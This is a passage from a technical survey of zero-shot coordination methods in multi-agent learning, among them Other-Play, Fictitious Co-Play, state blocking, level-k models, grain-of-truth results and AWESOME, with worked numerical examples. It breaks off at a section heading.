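Other-Play agents can score much lower in cross-play when their training leaves out a symmetry. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained Other-Play agents in a kitchen where only one cook sees the recipe. Earlier work that shuffled only the names of the two ingredients had reported a cross-play score of 47 there. Benintendi and colleagues also shuffled only the ingredients, but they centred each agent's view on the agent instead of placing it within a map of the whole kitchen, and the score rose to 117. With the map,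 the agents had developed extra conventions tied to fixed positions, which shuffling ingredients could not remove. The two setups were not otherwise identical, so the gain is only a rough measure of the missing symmetry's effect.

### When no option stands out

Other-Play doesn't help agents coordinate when their options are interchangeable. Benintendi and colleagues show this with a game in which two players must pick the same one of five interchangeable cards. Ordinary self-play agents always match their training partners but match other agents only one time in five. Other-Play agents match one time in five with everyone, including their training partners. An entropy bonus didn't help either, at any strength the researchers tried.

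People in this position might look at a card, notice where their partner is looking, and settle on one together. Benintendi and colleagues give agents a similar ability with a method called MATE. Each agent's network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of the image. Each agent also receives its partner's map from the previous step, translated into its own shuffled labels. An extra training term rewards each agent for attending to the objects its partner will attend to next.

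After seven steps of this, MATE agents chose the same card in 87% of games with their training partners (self-play) and 82% with agents from other runs (cross-play). Removing any part of the method reduced cross-play matches to chance. Without the shuffled labels, agents still matched perfectly in self-play, but without the partner's map or the extra training term, they matched only by chance there too.

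The comparison with Other-Play is somewhat uneven, because Other-Play agents in the card game could not observe each other before choosing. No training method could have raised their score above one in five without reintroducing a private convention. MATE also requires a partner that shares its attention map, which in practice means another MATE agent. A person would need something like an eye tracker, and Benintendi and colleagues did not test the method with people. In the kitchen with the hidden recipe, where the agents could see each other only part of the time, MATE scored 132 in cross-play, compared with 117 for Other-Play and 125 for a strong entropy bonus. The last two scores had standard errors of 11 and 14, so MATE's lead could be due to chance.

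### Practising with many self-play agents

Other-Play assumes that the partner used the same rule, which is rarely true of people. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduces Fictitious Co-Play, a two-stage method that makes a looser assumption, that the partner will resemble some self-play agent at some point in its training.

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, with different random seeds. Keep three copies of each, one from before training, one from when it earned half its final reward, and one from the end.
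2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent by reinforcement learning to score as well as possible with partners drawn from them at random.

The different seeds supply different conventions, and the earlier copies supply less skilled partners. Because the partners are frozen, the agent has to learn to adapt to them. In a driving game played over many days, for example, it would learn to watch which side of the road its partner takes and follow. If they met only once and the agent couldn't see its partner's choice beforehand, it could do no better than pick a side at random.

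The more conventions a game has, the smaller the share of them such a pool is likely to cover. With two equally likely conventions, 32 runs will almost certainly find both. In the landmark game, which has 6,840 codes, 32 runs have about a 0.5% chance of finding any particular code. Some conventions may never appear, however large the pool. In the stag hunt on a grid, self-play never found joint hunting, so a pool built this way would contain foragers and beginners but no hunters.

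Strouse and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked. The table shows the average number of soups the agent and its partner delivered per game across five kitchens.

| Training partners | With a human proxy | With new self-play agents of varied skill | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three copies of each agent | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Final copies only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Final copies only, with varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

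The range of skill mattered more than the number of agents. Training with all three copies of only 4 self-play agents led to 8.4 soups delivered with the human proxy, compared with 4.7 after training with 32 fully trained agents. Increasing the number of agents from 32 to 128 made almost no difference. This suggests that the kitchens have few conventions to learn, and that the harder part is coping with a partner who is slow or makes mistakes.

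The trial with people supports the same conclusion. Strouse and colleagues had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. The people stood still much of the time, as untrained self-play agents often do and fully trained ones rarely do. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other type of agent (p < 0.001 for each comparison), and participants preferred it as a partner.

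### Is it better than a little human data?

Another type of agent in this trial was trained against a model that imitates human play, the method of Carroll and colleagues. The comparison is fair in that the same people played with both types in the same kitchens. Participants delivered clearly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with the imitation-trained one, but preferred it only narrowly (p = 0.047).

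However, the clone had very little human play to learn from. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen, about 20 minutes of play at the speed of the trial, and used half of them for the training partner. The trial therefore compares a large supply of simulated partners with about ten minutes of human play per kitchen.

Other matched comparisons gave mixed results. In the trial by Liang and colleagues, agents trained with varied self-play partners did better than those trained with a single human clone in one kitchen, but worse in the other. In two-player Hanabi, off-belief learning scored higher than a best response to a clone trained on about 3,000 games, but lower than a best response to one trained on nearly 150,000. Simulated variety can make up for a lack of human data, but a large set of human records still seems useful.

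### Partners with human reaction times

An untrained network is an odd stand-in for a clumsy person, who usually knows what to do but does it late. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) built partners with this kind of limitation. In their version of the game Lunar Lander, two players must land a craft together, with one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters.

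The simulated partners learn to maximise the ordinary reward, but a program delays what they see and do. It adds an average of 140 to 190 milliseconds between an event and the response, then a pause of 120 to 150 milliseconds before the next action. It also hides changes in speed and tilt that fall below thresholds taken from studies of human perception. Each partner has its own delays and thresholds. Simmons and colleagues trained main-engine agents with 45 such partners, and others with 45 partners from Fictitious Co-Play or other methods. They then tested every agent with new partners of every kind.

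Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play averaged 280 with new partners of the kind they had trained with and 233 with other kinds. Agents trained with the constrained partners did better with other kinds, averaging 267, than with new partners of the kind they had trained with, where they averaged 203. Simmons and colleagues conclude that Fictitious Co-Play agents depend on the procedure that produced their training partners, while the agents trained with constrained partners don't.

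They also warn that these changes are not directly comparable, because the constrained partners are the hardest for every agent to play with. Their reported averages and differences let us estimate how the two types of agent did with the same partners.

| Agent trained with | Constrained partners | Fictitious Co-Play partners | The other two kinds, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203 | 277 | 262 |
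| Fictitious Co-Play partners | 183 | 280 | 258 |

Agents that had trained with Fictitious Co-Play partners scored only about 3 points more with them than agents that had never met such partners. The first group's fall of 48 points therefore reflects how easy those partners are more than dependence on them. The two groups differed most with slow, imprecise partners, where the gap was 20 points and its confidence interval ran from almost zero to 44.

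It is still unknown whether this helps with people. A trial with 100 participants is planned. In a pilot, 20 people landed the craft alone, and constrained agents played more like them than unconstrained agents did on 15 of 22 measures. The length of side-thruster presses matched especially well. But the constrained agents corrected a tilt after 131 milliseconds on average, while people took 286. The agents also differed much less from each other than people did in how long they held the main engine.

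Simulated partners can vary in their reflexes while sharing the same conventions. A designer could give simulated drivers every reaction time found in humans, but if they all learned to keep left, the agent would get no practice with drivers who keep right.

### Partners unlike the agent itself

A designer can train partners to behave differently from the current agent instead of collecting them from separate runs. *Bidirectional Distillation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a group of agents and, in each round, replaces a random subset of them with stand-ins controlled by a second network. That network's training alternates between two steps. Forward distillation moves it toward the agents' policy by reducing the divergence $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the agents' policy and $\tilde\pi$ the stand-ins'. Reverse distillation moves it away by increasing the same divergence.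 Because the second network learns only every few rounds, it lags behind the agents and resembles their past versions, so the method doesn't need to store them.

An entropy bonus would not have the same effect as reverse distillation. Suppose the agents keep left 90% of the time. Maximising entropy makes the stand-ins keep left 50% of the time, where the divergence is 0.37. The divergence rises to 1.76 if the stand-ins keep left only 10% of the time, so reverse distillation continues past the even split and produces drivers who keep right. Ordinary self-play fails to supply these partners.

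With only two options, the opposite of one convention is the other, but in a kitchen, the opposite of a good cook is more likely to be a bad cook than a good one with different habits. Feng and colleagues limit this risk by making the learning rate for reverse distillation a hundred times smaller than for forward distillation. They also prove an upper bound on an agent's error with new partners, which grows with the distance between test situations and the nearest training situations. The bound supports covering more situations in training, but it doesn't show that reverse distillation reaches the situations that real partners create.

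Bidirectional distillation scored highest of six methods in 22 of 25 test scenarios in Melting Pot, a set of games from DeepMind in which some of the trained agents play alongside agents that the testers trained separately. The five games tested included versions of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, where interests partly conflict, as well as cooperative games. The size of the method's lead is hard to judge because the published scores are rescaled so that the best method in each scenario gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In the game Coins, a standard method without special partners scored between 0.73 and 0.97 on this scale.

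### One partner and many kitchens

All the methods so far change the partner. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead train the agent with copies of itself and vary the environment. They first tried this on a small grid with two green squares, where two agents earn a reward as long as they stand on different squares. In the standard layout, each agent is equally far from both squares. Self-play agents settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails when one of them is paired with an agent from a training run that settled on the opposite rule.

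Jha and colleagues trained other agents by self-play, changing the positions of the squares and the players in every game and leaving out the standard layout. When these agents played in the standard layout with agents from other training runs, they reached 0.931 of the maximum score. An ideal player that always responds correctly to its partner would reach 0.955. The trained agents did significantly better than Fictitious Co-Play agents, which had trained in the standard layout with many partners.

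A likely explanation is that a convention such as "red goes up" is no use when the squares can be anywhere. The agents have to learn a rule that depends on the situation, such as going to the square that the other agent is not heading for, and separate training runs are more likely to find the same one. If so, the method assumes that arbitrary conventions stop working when the environment changes. A rule about the third tile from the left does stop working, but a rule about which side of the road to drive on works equally well in every town, so a driver that trains with its own copies on a million street maps will still keep to whichever side its run settled on.

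Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ different Overcooked kitchens, and trained agents on its kitchens for 3 billion steps, leaving out the five standard ones. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen with Fictitious Co-Play or E3T scored zero with new partners. E3T is a form of self-play that mixes random actions into the partner's play and trains the agent to predict what the partner will do. Agents from both methods had learned sequences of moves for one kitchen that did not work in others.

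In a trial, 80 people played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The cross-environment agents had never seen the kitchen they were tested in, while the others had trained in it. The cross-environment agents still scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001), though lower than E3T. Participants rated them as more adaptable and less frustrating than the other agents, and they collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents learned a general habit of getting out of the way because it helps in almost every kitchen, even if it sometimes means one fewer delivery.

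### Blocking states

Generating kitchens requires a simulator that the designer can change. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* describes a way to get some of the same variety from a single kitchen. During training, the method picks a state $\tilde s$ at random from those that the agents have visited and penalises a second policy for coming near it. At each step, this policy loses

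$$\frac{\alpha}{\lVert s - \tilde s\rVert + \epsilon},$$

which is largest when the current state $s$ is the blocked one. The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The second policy knows which state is blocked and learns by self-play to do the task another way, for example by walking round the other side of a counter. The main agent then practises half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these detouring partners. It plays for the ordinary reward and does not know which state its partner is avoiding.

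Some states are necessary to complete the task. If the blocked state is the one where a cook picks up a plate, the pair can't serve any soup, and the agent learns little from such a partner. The method therefore estimates how much reward the pair loses when each state is blocked, and gradually blocks the states that reduce reward most less often.

In one test, four agents had to spread out over four goals, which they can do in $4! = 24$ ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their training partners but 77 in cross-play. Fictitious Co-Play raised the cross-play score to only 236, while state blocking raised it to 957. The table shows cross-play scores in four of the standard Overcooked kitchens.

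| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| E3T | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 |
| Cross-environment cooperation | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

State blocking outperformed the other methods in every kitchen, and did so again in all five standard kitchens in a trial with 40 people. The researchers tuned its settings separately for each environment but ran the other methods as originally published, which probably accounts for part of the lead.

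The results in the table also differ from those of Jha and colleagues, who found that cross-environment agents did better than Fictitious Co-Play on average over the standard kitchens. In the table, the cross-environment agents do worse in three of the four. The amount of training may matter, since Jha and colleagues gave every method 3 billion steps, while the newer study gave the cross-environment agents 3 billion and Fictitious Co-Play 30 million. It isn't obvious why Fictitious Co-Play would do better with a hundredth of the training, unless longer training makes it fit its pool too closely.

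E3T's result is more puzzling. It scored highest with people in Jha and colleagues' trial, which used Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, but in this table it scores far below Fictitious Co-Play on both layouts. The two studies trained their agents separately, so the comparison is loose. Still, a designer choosing an agent by cross-play scores like these would have rejected the one that scored highest with people.

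### What language models bring

A language model may have learned a partner's conventions from human writing before the two interact, even though it has no records of that particular partner, because people write many of their conventions down. For example, it can learn from text that people in Japan drive on the left, but an agent trained only by self-play can't work this out.

Describing a partner's conventions to a language model is useful if those conventions exist in writing and the model can turn the description into good play. In the Hanabi challenge, DeepSeek-R1 had the players' conventions in writing and did well in three-player games. In two-player games it scored slightly below plain self-play, so knowing the conventions was evidently not enough to play well by them.

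The model must also identify which convention applies. The two GPT-3.5 models that blocked an emergency vehicle had learned the rules of different countries. A model trained on descriptions of both rules would still have needed to identify which country it was driving in.

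## What goes wrong when the others are not playing an equilibrium?

In the landmark game, a speaker can assign 20 symbols to three landmarks in $20^3 = 8{,}000$ ways, and a listener can interpret the symbols in $3^{20}$ ways, or about 3.5 billion, so there are about 28 trillion pairs of policies. If a newcomer assumes that the pair has settled on a working code, only 6,840 codes remain, and three records of the speaker, one for each landmark, are enough to identify the right one. The newcomer then also knows how the listener will react to those symbols, without any record of a listener. Observationally augmented self-play relies on this narrowing. Lerer and Peysakhovich expect it because a game usually has far fewer equilibria than policies and existing groups tend to have stable conventions.

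The second reason is convincing for driving. A driver who tries the right-hand side in a town that keeps left soon gives it up, so a rule of the road that has lasted for years has survived many such trials. It is less convincing for the village where everyone hunts on 3 days in 10. A villager who hunted every day would earn 1.5 a day on average, compared with 1 for foraging. But each hunt pays either 5 or nothing, so a villager would need more than 80 hunts to distinguish this gain from luck at two standard errors. The villagers could therefore keep hunting on 3 days in 10 for a long time without being in equilibrium.

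### People who stop reasoning early

In the guessing game, many players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. That target can't exceed 66.7, so nobody should guess higher. If nobody does, the target can't exceed 44.4, and so on down to the only equilibrium, where everyone guesses 0. *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) describes how Rosemarie Nagel ran this game in 1995 with groups of 15 to 18 people. People often guess well above 0.

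Level-k models explain this by assuming that people take only a few steps of reasoning. A level-0 player guesses at random, 50 on average. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. A level-$k$ player therefore guesses $50 \times (2/3)^k$, which gives 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 for levels 1, 2 and 3.

Suppose an agent joins a large group in which half the people are at level 1 and half at level 2. The average guess is 27.8 and the target 18.5. The level-2 players miss it by 3.7 and the level-1 players by 14.8, while an agent that guesses 0 misses by 18.5, more than anyone else. Self-play would not reveal this problem. The game has one equilibrium, so agents from every successful run guess 0 and do equally well in cross-play.

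The cognitive hierarchy model is a variant in which players realise that people at several lower levels are present. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) puts both models into one formula. If a share $f(h)$ of the population is at level $h$, a level-$k$ player gives level $h$ the weight

$$g_k(h) = \frac{p^{\,k-h} f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} p^{\,k-l} f(l)}.$$

When $p = 1$, players weigh the lower levels in their true proportions, as in the cognitive hierarchy. As $p$ approaches 0, all the weight moves to the level just below, which gives the level-k model. For example, suppose level-1 players are 1.5 times as common as level-0 players. A level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy then expects an average of $0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 33.3 = 40$ and guesses 26.7, compared with 22.2 in the level-k model.

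Costa-Gomes and Crawford tested people's initial responses to 16 different guessing games, before they could learn from experience. An agent meeting strangers for the first time faces the same kind of play, so models of these responses are most useful at the start. People may guess differently after several rounds, once they have seen earlier results.

Language models may also stop after a few steps of reasoning about what others will do. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) treats their depth of reasoning as a safety matter, because an agent that reasons more deeply can exploit one that doesn't. It also points out that many standard games cannot measure depth beyond a certain number of steps. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes that larger models reason more deeply, and that a model's depth depends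 mainly on the type of game it recognises. If the second hypothesis is right, a designer who measures a model's depth in a guessing game can't assume that it will reason as deeply in a negotiation.

### Partners who make mistakes

Another kind of model lets players make mistakes, but fewer of them when the mistakes cost more. In the quantal response equilibrium that McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, players favour actions with higher expected rewards and assume that others do the same. In the most common version, the logit, the probability of an action is proportional to

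$$e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

where $Q(a)$ is its expected reward given how the others play, and $\lambda$ sets how noisy the choices are. This is the formula for an anchored agent whose anchor gives every action the same probability. The Diplomacy algorithm of Jacob and colleagues replaces this uniform anchor with a clone of human play, so its simulated players lean toward human habits instead of erring at random. That is a softer assumption than exact equilibrium play.

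McKelvey and Palfrey prove that as the noise in the logit version vanishes, its equilibria approach Nash equilibria, and that in almost every game, starting with very noisy players and gradually reducing the noise singles out one Nash equilibrium. With the usual stag hunt payoffs of 5, 1 and 0, two very noisy players each hunt about half the time, so hunting earns about 2.5 on average and foraging earns 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the only quantal response equilibrium has each player hunting 98% of the time, and reducing the noise further leads to always hunting. If foraging earned 4, the same procedure would lead to foraging.

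Now suppose a partner hunts on 15% of days. Hunting with this partner earns $0.15 \times 5 = 0.75$ a day on average, while foraging earns 1. The agent has 20 records, 3 of hunting and 17 of foraging. In the two pure equilibria, a player either always hunts or always forages, so an agent that assumes an exact equilibrium can fit these records only with the mixed one, where each player hunts 20% of the time. Hunting and foraging earn the same in that equilibrium, so the agent has no reason to avoid hunting. If it hunts, it earns a quarter less than it would by foraging. It would lose as much if it had fitted the joint-hunting equilibrium, which could happen if the records came only from hunting days.

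A logit model with $\lambda = 0.14$ works better for this partner. It treats the partner as a forager who sometimes hunts by mistake, since the mistake lowers the partner's payoff by only 0.25 on average, and so the agent forages. The agent could instead count how often the partner hunts, but it would need many records. The true rate of 15% is only 5 points below the 20% at which hunting becomes worthwhile, and it takes around 140 records for a one-sided 95% margin of error to shrink to 5 points.

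The logit model can't explain every partner. In the village where everyone hunts on 3 days in 10, hunting earns 1.5 and foraging 1, so the villagers choose the better action less than half the time. No value of $\lambda$ produces this, because the model makes the better of two actions at least as likely as the worse one. A modeller could allow other kinds of errors, but *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that without further assumptions about the errors, the model can fit any behaviour in any one-shot game, and so predicts nothing. A designer therefore has to commit to some theory of how people make mistakes, and that theory can be wrong too.

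### Two kinds of drivers in one town

Suppose 60% of drivers in a town near a border always keep left and the other 40% keep right. With a random partner, a driver who keeps right earns 0.4 on average and could earn 0.6 by switching, so the drivers aren't in equilibrium. The mix can still last if new drivers keep arriving from both countries.

An agent that fits the left convention earns 0.6 on average. If it meets each driver only once and can't tell which kind it is facing, it can't do better. But if it meets the same driver for ten days, it can keep left on the first day and then copy the side the driver took. It then averages $(0.6 + 9)/10 = 0.96$ a day over the ten days, or 0.996 a day over 100 days.

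The agent can learn from records that each driver keeps to one side only if the records identify the drivers. Suppose it has 20 records without names, and 12 show a driver on the left. Neither convention allows this mixture, but the equilibrium in which everyone tosses a coin fits it well. An agent that accepts this explanation has no reason to watch its partner. If the records instead show ten named drivers twice each, and every driver took the same side both times, the coin-tossing explanation fits poorly, because ten coin-tossers would produce that pattern on average once in 1,024 tries.

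### Partners who are still learning

A group that is not yet playing an equilibrium may be moving towards one. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives the best-known positive result, for players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to them. Kalai and Lehrer prove that the players eventually predict each other accurately and play approximately a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that their beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others have chosen.

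To see why a grain is enough, suppose a player gives probability $w$ to the partner's true strategy $\sigma$. Whatever else the player believes, they give any sequence $h$ of the partner's moves a probability of at least $w\,\sigma(h)$ in advance. If the partner doesn't randomise, $\sigma(h) = 1$ for the moves the partner actually makes, so the product of the probabilities the player gave to those moves never falls below $w$. Each time the player considered the actual move no more than 50% likely, this product falls by at least half. With $w = 1/1{,}000$, that can happen at most nine times, however long the game lasts.

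*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some fixed day, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any such belief is a strategy of the same type, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. If the players also consider it possible that the other is playing tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be among the strategies they consider. For instance, a player who has defected may now have reason to cooperate again, which none of the original strategies does.

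Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than whatever it predicts. If two players each consider every program of up to 1,000 lines, a program that weighs them all and best-responds may well need to be longer. If so, each player follows a strategy that the other has ruled out.

Two negative results show how demanding the condition is. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain both in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. John Nachbar proved the first in 1997. It applies to games such as matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. In such games, no set of strategies can meet all of the following conditions.

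- The players learn to predict each other.
- The set remains the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic one whose moves the first always makes with at least some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response within the set.

In matching pennies, a player who can predict the other's next coin can win every round. A best-responding player never needs to randomise, since any mixture of actions earns at most as much as the best action in it. But if neither player randomises, at least one of them is failing to predict the other, because they can't both win.

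In the second result, from 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young add a tiny random amount to the payoffs. Suppose matching on heads pays 1.01 and matching on tails pays 1. The matching player is indifferent only if they believe the other will show heads with probability $1/2.01$, or about 49.75%. With any other belief, one side is strictly better and the player shows it for certain. Beliefs formed from experience will almost never equal that probability exactly. Foster and Young proved that for almost all such payoffs, the players neither learn to predict each other nor converge to an equilibrium.

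Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. The strategies can query a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that reports how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program itself queries the oracle. When a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. This randomness violates Nachbar's third condition, so his theorem does not apply. But the players need access to the same oracle, and a real computer can only approximate it, with no way to tell how close the approximation is. The construction shows that a grain of truth is possible in principle, but it gives no reason to think that people's beliefs contain one.

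Kalai and Lehrer's result also concerns equilibria of the repeated game, which can be very different from those of a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, but patient players can sustain cooperation in the repeated game. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) shows that rational learners who care only about the present converge to a single-round equilibrium, but in some games very patient learners can't. A designer who lists only the single-round equilibria may therefore leave out the equilibrium the partners reach.

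The theorem sets no limit on how long the players take to reach an equilibrium, so an agent may have to deal with them before they do. This is not always a disadvantage. Suppose two drivers each take the side that the other took the day before. If they start on opposite sides, they swap sides every day and never match. Each keeps left half the time, so an agent that studies records of their choices but ignores the order will conclude that they are choosing sides at random, which would make neither side a better choice for the agent. But an agent that keeps left every day will match either driver from the second day onward, because the driver will copy it.

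### Partners who want something else

To work out a group's equilibria, a designer also needs to know what its members want. In the driving game on a circular route of three streets, a driver who used both sides had to change sides twice per lap and lost 1.2 points in total by doing so, more than the 1 point gained by matching the partner on one more street. The only conventions were therefore driving on the left everywhere and driving on the right everywhere, and a record from one street was enough to tell them apart.

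Suppose the town's drivers don't mind changing sides. There are then eight possible conventions, one for each way of assigning sides to the three streets, and the drivers might have settled on left for the first street and right for the other two. An agent dislikes changing sides, and its designer wrongly assumed that the drivers do too. After seeing a record from the first street, the agent keeps left on all three streets. It earns 1, while keeping right on all three would have earned 2. Its mistake was on the two streets without records, where it could rely only on the assumed payoffs.

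Misjudged payoffs don't always lead to such mistakes. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents learned to hunt with partners that had trained on different payoffs, perhaps because they had enough records of hunting to make up for the difference.

An agent that predicts its partners only from what they do avoids this problem. Wyeth and colleagues point out that Kalai and Lehrer's players need to know only their own payoffs, because they don't assume that the others play well. But the agent then has only behaviour to learn from, so in the driving example it would need records from all three streets.

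### Equilibrium as a default

An agent can start by assuming that its partners play an equilibrium, then drop that assumption when the evidence goes against it. *AWESOME* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proposes an algorithm that does this. The name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium", where stationary players choose their actions with the same probabilities in every round. The algorithm is for games that repeat a single decision, with known payoffs and visible actions, and it works in blocks of rounds called epochs.

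1. Compute an equilibrium of the single round, and play your part in it for one epoch.
2. Compare how often each player took each action with the equilibrium's probabilities. If all the differences are below a threshold $\varepsilon_e$, carry on.
3. Otherwise, pick one action at random and play only that.
4. After each later epoch, switch to another action if it would have earned clearly more against what the others did in that epoch.
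5. If any player's action frequencies change by more than a threshold $\varepsilon_s$ from one epoch to the next, forget everything and go back to playing the equilibrium.

The epochs become longer and the thresholds smaller, so random variation is less and less likely to trigger a restart, while the algorithm can detect smaller real differences. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that AWESOME learns a best response to players who are stationary or eventually become so, and that AWESOME players converge to a Nash equilibrium when they play each other. AWESOME was the first algorithm with both guarantees for all finite repeated games. The second guarantee assumes that all copies compute the same equilibrium at the start, which is a natural assumption for copies of one program but not for unfamiliar agents.

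The partner who hunts on 15% of days shows how slowly AWESOME can adapt. Suppose it starts with the joint-hunting equilibrium. After one epoch it sees that the partner mostly forages and picks an action at random. If it picks foraging, it already has the best response. If it picks hunting, it switches only when foraging would have earned more by a margin of

$$n\,|A|\,\varepsilon_s\,\mu = 2 \times 2 \times \varepsilon_s \times 5 = 20\,\varepsilon_s,$$

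where $n$ is the number of players, $|A|$ the number of actions, and $\mu$ the difference between the player's best and worst payoffs. Foraging earns 0.25 more, so $\varepsilon_s$ has to fall below 0.0125. But the partner's hunting rate varies by chance, and it stays within 1.25 percentage points from one epoch to the next 95% of the time only if an epoch lasts about 6,500 days. With shorter epochs, the algorithm would often mistake chance for a change in behaviour and restart. Conitzer and Sandholm designed it to have the guarantees and acknowledge that some of its steps, such as forgetting everything at a restart, may be wasteful in practice.

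### How much safety to give up

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is safe but doesn't take advantage of a weak opponent. A best response to a model of the opponent does, but it can lose badly if the model is wrong. *Restricted Nash response*, a method from computer poker, lets the designer choose something in between. The designer assumes that the opponent follows the model $\hat\rho$ with probability $p$ and is otherwise free to choose the most damaging reply. The agent's policy $x$ then maximises

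$$p\,V(x, \hat\rho) + (1-p)\,\min_y V(x, y).$$

With $p = 0$, the result is an equilibrium policy, and with $p = 1$ a best response to the model.

For example, in rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an agent might model its opponent as playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this opponent, paper earns 0.25 on average, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. Solving the formula for different values of $p$ gives three policies.

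| Trust in the model ($p$) | Policy | Average against the model | Average in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The middle policy gets two-thirds of the possible gain from the weak opponent but risks only a third of the possible loss. If 80% of opponents fit the model and the rest play the most damaging reply, it earns $0.8 \times 0.167 - 0.2 \times 0.333 = 0.067$ a round. Always playing paper would earn 0, the same as the equilibrium policy.

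The same calculation is possible in cooperative games, but the worst case is harder to interpret. In the driving game, the most damaging partner deliberately crashes by always choosing the opposite side from the agent. An agent that gives much weight to such partners will toss a coin to choose its side, even if most of the drivers it meets keep left. For cooperative tasks, a designer would probably do better to consider the range of habits real partners might have and mistakes they might make.

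### When the best response is harder to find

An agent that gives up the equilibrium assumption has to learn a best response to whatever its partners actually do. That sounds like the easier problem, because the agent no longer needs to reason about what is best for anyone else. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) show in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* that it can be the harder one. For two-player zero-sum Markov games, they give an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium in a number of games proportional to

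$$\frac{H^6\,S\,(A+B)}{\epsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $H$ is the number of steps in a game, $S$ the number of states, $A$ and $B$ the numbers of actions available to the two players, and $\epsilon$ the acceptable error. All of these enter as modest powers, so the work grows at a manageable rate.

Learning a best response to a fixed opponent is manageable when the opponent's actions depend only on the current state. Bai and colleagues prove that when those actions can depend on the whole history of the game, learning a best response is as hard as a problem called learning parity with noise, even with two states and two actions per player. Computer scientists believe no efficient method exists for this problem, and some encryption schemes depend on its difficulty.

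Suppose a partner watches an agent for 30 days and then chooses a side of the road. The partner keeps left if the agent kept left an odd number of times on certain secret days, and keeps right otherwise, apart from occasional mistakes. There are about a billion possible sets of secret days. An agent that has guessed all but one of the secret days still predicts the partner no better than a coin toss if it chose its own side at random on the missing day, so it can't find the set by gradual improvement. If the partner never made mistakes, the agent could find the days by solving a system of equations after a few dozen of these 30-day trials. Nobody knows an efficient way to find them when the partner does make mistakes, even though the trials soon contain enough information to identify them.

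The comparison depends on the type of game. With more players or mixed interests, equilibria are also hard to compute, so assuming one doesn't always make the agent's task easier. Human partners are unlikely to follow secret parity rules. If a partner remembers only the last few rounds, the agent can treat those rounds as part of the current state and learn a best response in the ordinary way. With two actions per player, a memory of three rounds multiplies the number of states by $4^3 = 64$, and a memory of ten rounds multiplies it by more than a million. With ten rounds, the agent can learn in practice only if the partner reacts to many of those histories in similar ways.

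## What can be guaranteed if partners are learners and not equilibrium players?

Some partners who adapt to an agent can prevent it from learning to cooperate with them even if it has unlimited computing power, which would be enough to find the secret days. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves this for a single decision that two players repeat forever. The result holds even though the agent knows the payoffs and there is always some simple policy with which the partner would cooperate.

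### One mistake, punished forever

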